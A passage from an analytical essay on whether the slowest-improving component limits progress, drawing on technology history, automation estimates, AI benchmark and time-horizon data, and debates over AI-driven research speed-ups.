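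The model gives a reason for premise 2, that the laggard stays slow, but it leaves out most of the ways premise 3 could fail. Its engineers choose components at random and never change the design network, which is how the components affect one another. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better and that real technologies often improve through changes to this network.

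In this model, redesigning a system around its bottleneck helps more than redirecting effort to the bottleneck, because a redesign permanently changes the rate of progress while redirected effort gives a modest one-off gain. If the engineers in the seven-component example worked only on the slowest component, they would make seven times as many attempts on it. But when γ is 1, the component's cost falls with the fourth root of the number of attempts, so it would be at most about 40 percent lower at any given time. If they instead redesigned the system so that d\* fell from 4 to 2, a tenfold cost reduction would take a hundred times as many attempts rather than ten thousand. The switch to alternating current was a redesign of this kind.

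The model has less evidence behind it than its clear results might suggest. McNerney and colleagues plotted historical costs for coal plants, ethanol, photovoltaic cells and transistors, and fitted a curve of the predicted shape to each. They did not measure the technologies' complexity, so the curves do not test the claim that the hardest component sets the pace. When γ times d\* is 3, the model implies that costs fall about 20 percent each time the number of attempts doubles, which is close to a typical figure in studies that use cumulative production as a stand-in for attempts. But γ is hard to measure separately, so many combinations of γ and d\* would fit equally well.

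In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, Basnet and Magee (2016) tested the link between complexity and progress on 27 technologies, whose performance improved by 3 to 65 percent a year. They took the 100 most-cited patents for each technology and counted six words that often signal a conflict between parts of a design, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Technologies whose patents used these words less often tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the word count accounts for about a third of the variation in rates.

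Patents for aircraft and electric power transmission had some of the highest counts, while those for CT and MRI scanners had some of the lowest. Basnet and Magee cite an engineering explanation for such differences. Machines that handle a lot of power have powerful side effects, and limits on weight and size often force one part to do several jobs. Computer chips use very little power, so their designers can keep the parts more separate. If this is right, robots may improve more slowly than the chips that control them. But the word count is a crude measure of how parts interact. It also measures the average interaction in a technology, so the result supports the idea that complexity slows progress, but it doesn't show that the single worst component sets the pace.

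### Electric motors and factory buildings

Sometimes the lagging component lies outside the new technology. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David responded in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by comparing computers with electric motors, which had also taken decades to raise productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson see a paradox similar to Solow's in more recent technologies.

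In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Engineers arranged the machines around the shafts, and factories often had several floors to keep the shafts short. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept everything else. This saved some fuel but did little to improve the rest of the process.

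The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work flowed, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others, but they had to rebuild their factories to do so.

In 1899, 17 years after Edison opened the Pearl Street power station, electric motors provided only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share passed half around 1919 and three quarters by 1929. Annual productivity growth in US manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of that increase, although this correlation does not prove that the motors caused it.

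This case is harder to fit into Rosenberg's account. The bottleneck was fairly obvious, and good motors existed well before most factories used them. But for years, owners whose old factories were still profitable had little incentive to replace them. Architects and engineers also needed experience with the new layouts before they could design them well. Better motors would not have solved either problem. Better AI models may likewise do little for a company that has not reorganised its work around them.

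### How many tasks machines have taken over

Individual cases can't show how fast the limit has moved across a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti try to measure this for the United States since 1950, treating the tasks that people still do as the lagging part. This requires knowing what share of all tasks machines did at each date, which official statistics don't include.

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector, including only tasks that people could do in principle and that the sector needed both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task at intervals of about a decade, giving a percentage for partly automated tasks. They averaged these estimates, weighting every task equally.

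The estimated share of tasks automated in private business as a whole rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people therefore fell from 67 percent to 19 percent, with about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks automated each year. At that rate, that share halves about every 40 years. Across sectors, the rate ranged from 1.6 percent a year in retail to 4.2 percent in computers and electronics.

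Jones and Tonetti combine these figures with standard data on output, wages and capital. They estimate that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in private business as a whole, and at least 3.2 points faster in each of the five sectors they studied. They then ask how much growth the economy would have lost if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did.

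According to the model, freezing automation would have eliminated at least 87 percent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Total factor productivity grew about 1.2 percent a year, multiplying by 2.4 over the period, but with automation frozen it would have risen by at most about 12 percent. Growth would have slowed this much because machines' share of costs would have fallen almost to zero as their tasks became cheaper. The share was instead 42 percent in 2023 because firms kept giving machines new tasks.

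The loss was smaller in individual sectors: 28 percent of productivity growth in agriculture, 57 percent in motor vehicles, 50 percent in both retail and software, and 20 percent in computers. Most of these figures come from freezing automation in 1987, which left less time for losses to build up, but the agriculture freeze began in 1950.

The 87 percent figure depends on how automation's contribution to growth is measured, and another method in the same paper puts that contribution at zero. That method counts only the switch from a worker to a machine, which saves nothing if the firm switches when both cost the same. The gains come later, as the machine improves, and only the freeze calculation includes them. The freeze calculation also rests on the assumption that machines would have improved just as quickly if nobody could use them for new tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research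 effort would probably have shifted in that case.

### How reliable the estimate is

The size of the effect depends heavily on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. If σ is 0.1, at least 57 percent of growth is lost. If it is 0.5, at least 134 percent is lost, which would mean that productivity fell. Automation therefore explains most of the growth throughout this range.

The result depends even more on ChatGPT's judgements. Jones and Tonetti estimate the gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement from this inequality:

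$$\text{gap} \geq \frac{1}{s_K}\left(g_{TFP} - g_A + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}\right)$$

Here the first two terms are the growth rates of total factor productivity (1.2 percent a year) and labour's effective productivity (2.3 percent), and s<sub>K</sub> is machines' share of costs (0.35). The last term contains x, the yearly rate of automation. Since 1.2 minus 2.3 is −1.1, the right-hand side is positive only if the last term exceeds 1.1, which requires x to be above about 0.8 percent when σ is 0.3.

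When Jones and Tonetti halve their figure of 1.7 percent, the minimum gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and they give no figure for the growth lost. The true gap could still be large, but the data would no longer show that it is. The main historical finding would therefore be undermined if the 1.7 percent figure were twice the true value.

The estimate of x could be wrong for several reasons. Jones and Tonetti have not yet repeated the exercise enough times to calculate a margin of error. They also told ChatGPT not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanised. This was reasonable, since a list without such tasks would miss past automation, but it might tilt the list towards them. The list also leaves out tasks that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing a computer. If many of the new tasks need people, the human share of work has fallen less than estimated.

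The numbers have also changed between versions. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti estimated that the gap was at least 5 points and found that the freeze would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth. They called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. According to a summary of their February talk, automation contributed around half of past growth. The figures of at least 3 points and 87 percent come from the version dated 29 March.

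There is probably a later version of the paper too. The forecasts in Jones's May 2026 slides already differ from those in the March paper. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post, describes the paper as using a century of data and a σ of 0.2, neither of which matches the March version. With the March data, a σ of 0.2 would put the minimum loss between 57 and 87 percent, but the longer data series could change that.

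The share of US business income that goes to computers offers some evidence for weak links. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent even as computing power grew enormously. Jones and Tonetti point out that a σ below 1 would predict this decline. The earlier rise also fits their model if firms were giving computers new tasks quickly enough at the time. But because the model can explain both a rise and a fall, this evidence supports it only modestly.

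### How fast the limit moves

Lagging components held back the technologies around them, but most of these limits eventually eased. This took about 14 years for long-distance electric power, around 40 for electric factories, and longer still for batteries. This history gives little support to the idea that a lagging component usually limits progress permanently, or that a strong incentive is enough to remove the limit quickly.

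Whether AI would shorten these delays depends on what causes them. The power loom took decades of invention, and AI good at engineering might have shortened that considerably. Factory owners in 1900 already had the motors they needed, and part of the delay came from old buildings that were still worth using. Faster invention would have helped them less, unless it had also made new factories much cheaper to build.

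Bayesian Investor thinks the historical pace is a poor guide because AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data series end between 2017 and 2023, which would be too early to show much effect. The objection is reasonable, but past data can't confirm it. The computer and the internet were also useful for a wide range of tasks, but did not obviously speed up automation across the economy. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, firms automated about 1.6 percent of the remaining human tasks each year from 1950 to 1975, 1.9 percent from 1975 to 2000, and 1.7 percent from 2000 to 2023.

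## How unevenly AI capabilities advance: the benchmark data

AI systems can solve problems that defeat most people yet fail at something a child could do. The Indian Express gives two examples. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, had named this unevenness "jagged intelligence" in 2024. He wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and that "it's not always obvious which is which". He thought people were different because many human abilities are highly correlated and improve together from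 birth to adulthood.

Premise 2 also requires the slowest-improving capability to stay slow. Whether it does depends on how wide the gaps between capabilities are, whether the same capabilities stay behind, and whether progress on one carries over to others. If lagging capabilities usually catch up within a year or two, or improve automatically as others do, they would delay a takeoff only briefly.

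### A profile of ten mental abilities

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, cover one kind of task. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to cover mental ability as a whole. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and tested two OpenAI models on them, using tasks like those psychologists give people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a model that scored 100 would match a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

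| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience, such as a grocery list from last week's conversation. GPT-4 also scored zero on reasoning, vision and hearing, but GPT-5 improved on all three, so most of the worst gaps narrowed within two and a half years. Memory retrieval did not improve, because both models made up facts too often to earn any points for accuracy. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues listed only these two models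 on their website, so how newer models would score is unknown.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its horsepower, and they think memory storage may be the most serious limit. But their total score is the sum of ten scores, so a strength can fully make up for a weakness. They acknowledge that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be severely limited, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores for that reason.

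*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-scores the same results so that weak abilities count for more. On working memory, GPT-5 scored 100 percent for text, 50 for tasks that combine senses, 25 for images and 0 for sound. The ordinary average of these scores is 44 percent. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is about 2 percent, and it is above zero only because the calculation apparently replaces zero with a tiny number. The same answers can therefore amount to almost half of human ability or almost none of it, depending on how well we assume strengths make up for weaknesses, which the tests did not measure.

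Developers already compensate for models' poor memory by giving them a very long context (the text a model can consider at once) or letting them search for documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and will fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, premise 3 holds for long jobs even though it fails for short ones.

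### Time horizons in different fields

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provides a way to check the engine comparison against performance on real tasks. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. In January, METR (2026) published estimates of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It later corrected a mistake that had inflated recent values by up to about 20 percent, which still leaves a gain of about 50-fold. Long-term memory storage stayed at zero throughout, so the weakest ability cannot have strictly limited the whole.

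But METR's tasks are mostly self-contained jobs in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a capable newcomer could start without knowing the project. They need little long-term memory, so the models' lack of it did little to hurt their performance. It could hurt their performance far more in a job where people rely on months of experience with the same customers or code.

In May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of about 16 hours, the point at which METR's tasks no longer give reliable measurements, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The frontier horizon doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 to 2025, but METR's January estimates imply that it has doubled every 89 days since 2024.

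METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and found large differences between fields. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, such as changing settings or filling in forms, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two minutes, but were growing about as fast. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind.

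A capability that is two years behind the others but improving at the same rate would delay full automation by about two years, however fast the others were improving. It would not reduce the long-run rate of progress.

Self-driving looked more like the laggard that premise 2 describes, and it was the only field in the comparison where the gap was clearly widening. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's driving system doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, it would grow 8-fold in five years, while a horizon that doubled every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold. The self-driving estimate covers only one company's system, and METR had to use a different method for it, based on the time between failures.

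METR found no field in which progress had stopped, but warned that it had data on too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. As of September 2026 METR still relied on this comparison and expected horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### How much shorter the reliable horizon is

A 50 percent success rate is too low for most jobs. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and the curve implies a fixed relation between the horizon at 50 percent and the horizon at any other rate. If h is the 50 percent horizon, a model completes a task of length t with probability p, where

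$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\beta \log_2(h/t)}$$

The left side is the odds of success, and β measures how quickly they fall as tasks get longer. On METR's own tasks, β averaged about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

A model's calculated 80 percent horizon, the length of task it would complete 80 percent of the time, is about one-fifth of its 50 percent horizon. Its 99 percent horizon is about 200 times shorter than its 50 percent horizon. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would therefore have an 80 percent horizon of a little over three hours and a 99 percent horizon of about five minutes.

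The time lag is smaller than these ratios suggest. METR reports very similar trends for the 50 and 80 percent horizons. If both double every four months, the 80 percent horizon will reach the current 50 percent horizon in about nine months. If the 99 percent horizon doubled at the same rate, it would take about two and a half years to reach that level. This last figure is speculative, since METR says that measuring a 99 percent horizon accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

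Repeated attempts help a model less when its failures cluster on particular tasks than when they occur at random. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited attempts, GPT-5 would therefore probably not succeed on much more than two-thirds of these tasks.

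Newer models still seem to have a reliability gap. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on a test of finding and analysing figures in real spreadsheets and reports. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5 percent, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5 percent, if it got each of them right four times out of five. The difference matters to an employer because people can learn to handle certain questions themselves if the model fails the same ones every time, but somebody has to check every answer if it can fail any question.

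### Which laggards caught up

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, seemed to expose an especially deep weakness. It is a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions, which untrained people can work out by playing. At first the highest score by any leading model was 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6 (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In July the foundation reported 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, and on 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. The test gives higher scores for using fewer moves, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra needed fewer than the human baseline to carry out a solution.

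All that took less than six months. Part of the original weakness, though, came from the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7 percent with that harness and 99.9 percent on the same day with an adapter that kept its hidden reasoning from one call to the next. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol retain its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. With them, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

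So models were failing a test of learning partly because the software around them discarded what they had worked out. As with the missing e-mail account in the Cochrane reviews, the low score was real, but it could also be raised without training a cleverer model. The result also suggests that workarounds for poor memory can help more than Hendrycks and colleagues expected, at least over the length of a game.

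Advanced mathematics also lagged at first. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI (2026), *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent. Epoch AI had replaced the test set in between, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and the new version has 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. The correction can explain only part of the rise, because even if errors had made 42 percent of the old problems impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58 percent on them.

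Models improved more slowly on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many academic subjects. The best models scored below 10 percent when it came out in January 2025, and that November Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5 percent without tools.

Computer use is harder to judge because the test has changed. The original OSWorld benchmark consists of simple tasks on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that people completed about 73 percent of them, taking a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40 percent. Inaccurate mouse clicks appeared in about three-quarters of the failures that OSWorld's creators examined. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reported 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, so the new tasks are evidently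 much longer. OpenAI claims further improvement in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Computer use has fairly clearly improved a great deal, but the scores on the two versions cannot show by how much.

| Test | Earlier best score | Later score | Change to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | None (standard harness) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) | Corrected problems, 43 instead of 50 |
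| Humanity's Last Exam | Below 10% (January 2025) | 37.5% (November 2025) | Somewhat fewer questions |
| Computer use | A little over 40% (2025) | 72.6% (September 2026) | OSWorld 2.0 instead of OSWorld |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 out of 10 (GPT-4, 2023) | 0 out of 10 (GPT-5, 2025) | None |

There is less data on physical work, and progress there looks slower. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in November 2026 with a success rate of 96 percent, or one mistake in every 25 attempts. If mistakes are independent, the robot would complete ten attempts without a mistake about two-thirds of the time. Sorting is a narrow, repetitive job, so the figure is weak evidence of how soon a robot could repair a boiler in somebody's house. Without an earlier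 score on the same task, it also can't be used to calculate a rate of progress.

The lagging capabilities that caught up quickest produce results that a computer can score in seconds, such as a mathematical answer or a finished game. Developers can therefore run many thousands of attempts and train the model on the successful ones. Driving and repair work are slower to test because they happen in real time, and memory over weeks takes weeks to test properly. This explanation fits the pattern, but five or six cases are too few to establish it. If it is right, premise 2 is more plausible for some capabilities than for others.

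### The common factor in benchmark scores

A lagging capability might improve even if nobody works on it, because progress elsewhere carries over. The main evidence is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI swaps these two figures in its notes on method, but they are fairly close either way.

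The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this agreement. Epoch AI uses it to combine many benchmarks into one scale, so that people can compare models that never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Roughly, it assumes that

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Each model gets a single C for every benchmark, so the index takes a general capability for granted. The question is how well that assumption fits.

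A single measure of general capability fits the benchmark data quite well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. The best sum accounted for about half of it and gave every major benchmark a positive weight of similar size. A second, much weaker pattern was only borderline significant, and the remaining patterns were no larger than random data would produce.

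Models that scored high on the second pattern were good at multi-step tasks, including computer use, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which gave the pattern the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on multi-step coding, and the benefit apparently did not extend fully to mathematics.

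Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which probably makes the results look more unified than they are.

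### Why a common factor need not mean carry-over

Scores can rise together even when no skill helps any other. Suppose that developers improve mathematics and coding through completely separate work, and that both get better each year. Newer models will then beat older ones at both. Let each model's two scores equal its release date plus two unrelated random amounts, and let V be the variance of the release dates divided by the variance of either random amount. The correlation between the scores is

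$$\frac{V}{V+1}$$

If the standard deviation of release dates is twice that of the random amounts, V is 4 and the correlation is 0.8; if it is half, V is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.2. Neither correlation involves any carry-over from mathematics to coding.

Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. Its data on METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Benchmarks that cover only recent models may agree less. The median correlation of 0.73 is therefore much weaker evidence of carry-over than it appears.

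Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay for work on each. Both explanations predict similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent explanation, and the amount developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries stronger evidence. The spending is not decisive either, because specialised training might still improve performance on other tasks.

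If the common factor is deep, general progress also improves the slowest capabilities, which casts doubt on premise 2 of the weakest-link argument. If it is contingent, a slow capability improves when somebody pays for the necessary data and computing power. Developers could still afford to do that for hundreds of skills at once, as Epoch AI points out, but progress on the less profitable ones would depend on continued investment.

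### Hanson's case that intelligence has many dimensions

The economist Robin Hanson argues that gains in mathematics and coding will spread little to other areas. In a November 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he asks whether an AI trained to be superhuman in a few areas would learn everything else far more easily, or developers would have to work on many areas separately. He has considered this a central question about AI since 1984, and it was one of his main disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence.

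Hanson argues that people who learn mathematics best can usually learn many other hard tasks, so a country that selected people for important jobs by mathematical ability might do quite well. But a country that trained everyone mainly in mathematics would not get rich, partly because the world needs few mathematical consultants and partly because mathematics does little to make people productive in other professions. Abilities can therefore be highly correlated even when training only one of them brings little benefit.

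He suggests that some people may be smarter because they have a few general methods that help them learn anything faster, or because they have better brain hardware, which lets them apply the same large stock of particular skills more quickly and reliably. He mostly favors the hardware explanation. If AI is similar, a model that became vastly better at mathematics and coding would not learn most other tasks much faster. He thinks even an explosive improvement in those two fields would take decades to reach most of the economy.

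Hanson's argument about people is a good one, but it does not settle the question for AI because he presents no measurements of how much training a model in mathematics improves its other abilities. He points out that AI has made little progress in most other jobs and that programmers' pay and employment have not noticeably risen. However, slow adoption could produce the same result even if the models were capable, so this is weak evidence about the structure of intelligence.

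His account is also compatible with Epoch AI's common factor. A larger model with more computing power is a little like a better brain, and could raise all the scores together. Extra training on mathematics is more like giving that brain mathematics lessons, and would mainly raise one score, as seems to have happened with Claude and coding. Whether the slowest capabilities improve along with the rest would then depend on which kind of progress produces the next gains. Hanson notes that mathematics and coding have probably improved fastest because their results are easy to verify, which suggests that much recent progress has been of the narrower kind.

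Epoch AI suggests testing this more directly by finding an unusual task that developers have not trained for and checking whether performance on it follows the common factor. ARC-AGI-3 came close to this. At launch, models that did well on most other benchmarks scored almost nothing on it, which favours Hanson. Within six months a general-purpose model scored 62.7 percent, which might favour the other side, but by then developers knew about the test and had an incentive to work on that kind of task.

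### What benchmark scores leave out

Comparing slow-improving capabilities requires a common scale, which percentages on different tests do not provide. A score of 40 percent on one test and 60 percent on another might mean only that the second has easier questions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar criticism of measures that combine several tests. The Epoch index works like IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. The index can show that one model is ahead of another, but a claim that progress doubled in speed depends partly on the formula used to calculate the index.

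Time horizons avoid some of this by measuring every field in human time. But they work only where longer tasks are harder for AI, and METR found fields where that is barely true. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82 percent of questions about videos shorter than two minutes, and still 67 percent of those about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Time horizons can also rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original set took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR has since enlarged the set, and the long-run doubling time did not change, which gives some reassurance about the trend but not about any single model's score.

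High scores also hide differences between models. In the formula behind the Epoch index, with a = 1, one extra unit of capability raises a score of 50 percent to 73 percent, but a score of 95 percent only to 98. Once several models score near the top, small errors in the test can outweigh real differences between them, and progress in a field can seem to have stopped when it is continuing.

The choice of tests probably makes it look easier than it is for AI to catch up in its weak areas. Researchers have little reason to publish a test that models already pass, so they build tests around current weaknesses. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, excluded questions that leading models could answer. Scores on such a test start near zero by design, and some of the early weakness may be specific to its questions. METR adds that researchers may favour fields where they expect progress soon. Developers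 then train towards whatever people measure, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that some train on material very similar to the test. Rewording the questions can expose this, because a model that has only memorised answers will do worse.

Even real progress on a benchmark may not carry over to ordinary work. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and are easy to score automatically, which makes them easier to improve on. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

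The capabilities that lag most may have no benchmark. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and the tests in its comparison cover almost none of the key skills for either job. Nobody can say how far behind AI is at calming a frightened patient or deciding whom to promote, or how fast it is improving. Yet METR expects the timing and speed of automation to depend on the last skills that AI acquires.

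## Whether the slowest step limits AI research itself

AI companies already use AI to build better AI, and this loop is the main reason for expecting a fast takeoff. Thorstad objected that one slow part of AI research could delay the whole loop. The size of the delay would depend on which part is slow, how much of the work it makes up, and whether researchers can manage without it.

### The steps and inputs of AI research

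AI research involves choosing a question, writing code to test an idea, running the experiment and judging the result. People and AI systems can both do the thinking, but experiments also need computing power, or compute. AI labour needs compute too, because every copy of an AI system runs on chips. The compute used to run a finished model is called inference compute.

Experiments use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models and the rest to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

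Evidence about which steps AI does badly is mixed. In studies reviewed by Cunningham and colleagues, leading models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but fail most complex debugging problems. Reviewers have rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, but a study of fully autonomous research found weaknesses in carrying out the work and in taste, meaning good judgement about what to try. Models' taste may be improving. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

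### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, describes a very fast version of this loop. It estimates how much faster AI research would go than with people alone at each of four milestones: 5 times faster with a superhuman coder, 25 times with a superhuman AI researcher, 250 times with a superintelligent AI researcher, and 2,000 times with general superintelligence.

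Critics have used Amdahl's law to argue against the larger speedups. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives almost no help with the remaining 10. Those 10 make up at least 1 percent of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster. This limit rules out the 250-fold and 2,000-fold speedups but not the 25-fold one. If the 10 activities made up 5 percent of the work, the limit would be 20-fold, which would rule out the 25-fold speedup too.

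Defenders of the scenario reply that its milestones already account for the weakest skill. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Adding human researchers to a team of such systems would therefore achieve almost nothing. Even if the AI is only as good as people at those last 10 activities, it might do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000.

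The reply works, but if the milestone includes every skill that research needs, the hardest skill to automate is still a weak link, because it determines when AI reaches the milestone. AI 2027 allows between 1.5 and 10 years of work at the human pace to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. At five times that pace, this would take between about four months and two years. A critic can accept the definition of the milestone and still think the last few skills need much longer.

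The definition of AI research also matters. Besides coding and designing experiments, building a better model involves collecting data, hiring people to check it and keeping data centres running. A narrow definition leaves some of this work for people to do, which lowers the speed-up, while a broad one makes the milestone harder to reach.

Some people have suggested that Amdahl's law could favour AI, because people may be very slow at one part of AI research that accounts for most of the delay. If 199 tasks take people a year each and one takes them 100 years, a team working on all of them at once needs 100 years. An AI system that was half as fast at the ordinary tasks but 100 times faster at the hard one would finish in two years. This is possible in principle, but nobody has identified such a task in AI research.

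Thinking faster also can't shorten a three-week experiment. It might help an AI researcher learn more from each experiment or need fewer of them, but the defenders do not show in their reply that it would. A better-supported objection to a rapid takeoff is therefore that compute, rather than any skill, is the slowest part of AI research.

### The compute objection

A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with hardware held fixed. Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out the main objection to this possibility before arguing against it. The objection is that researchers need compute to run experiments and find out what works, and AI systems could use the available compute more efficiently only up to a point. Meanwhile, new ideas get harder to find, so each one takes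 more experiments than the last, and progress slows.

Economists can make this precise with the CES function, with cognitive labour and compute as inputs and the speed of software progress as the output. If σ is below 1, the formula for infinitely productive tasks gives the maximum speed-up from unlimited cognitive labour. Davidson assumes that compute makes up half of research costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate of about two-thirds, which lowers the maximum speed-up considerably.

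| σ | Maximum speed-up if compute is half of costs | If compute is two-thirds of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
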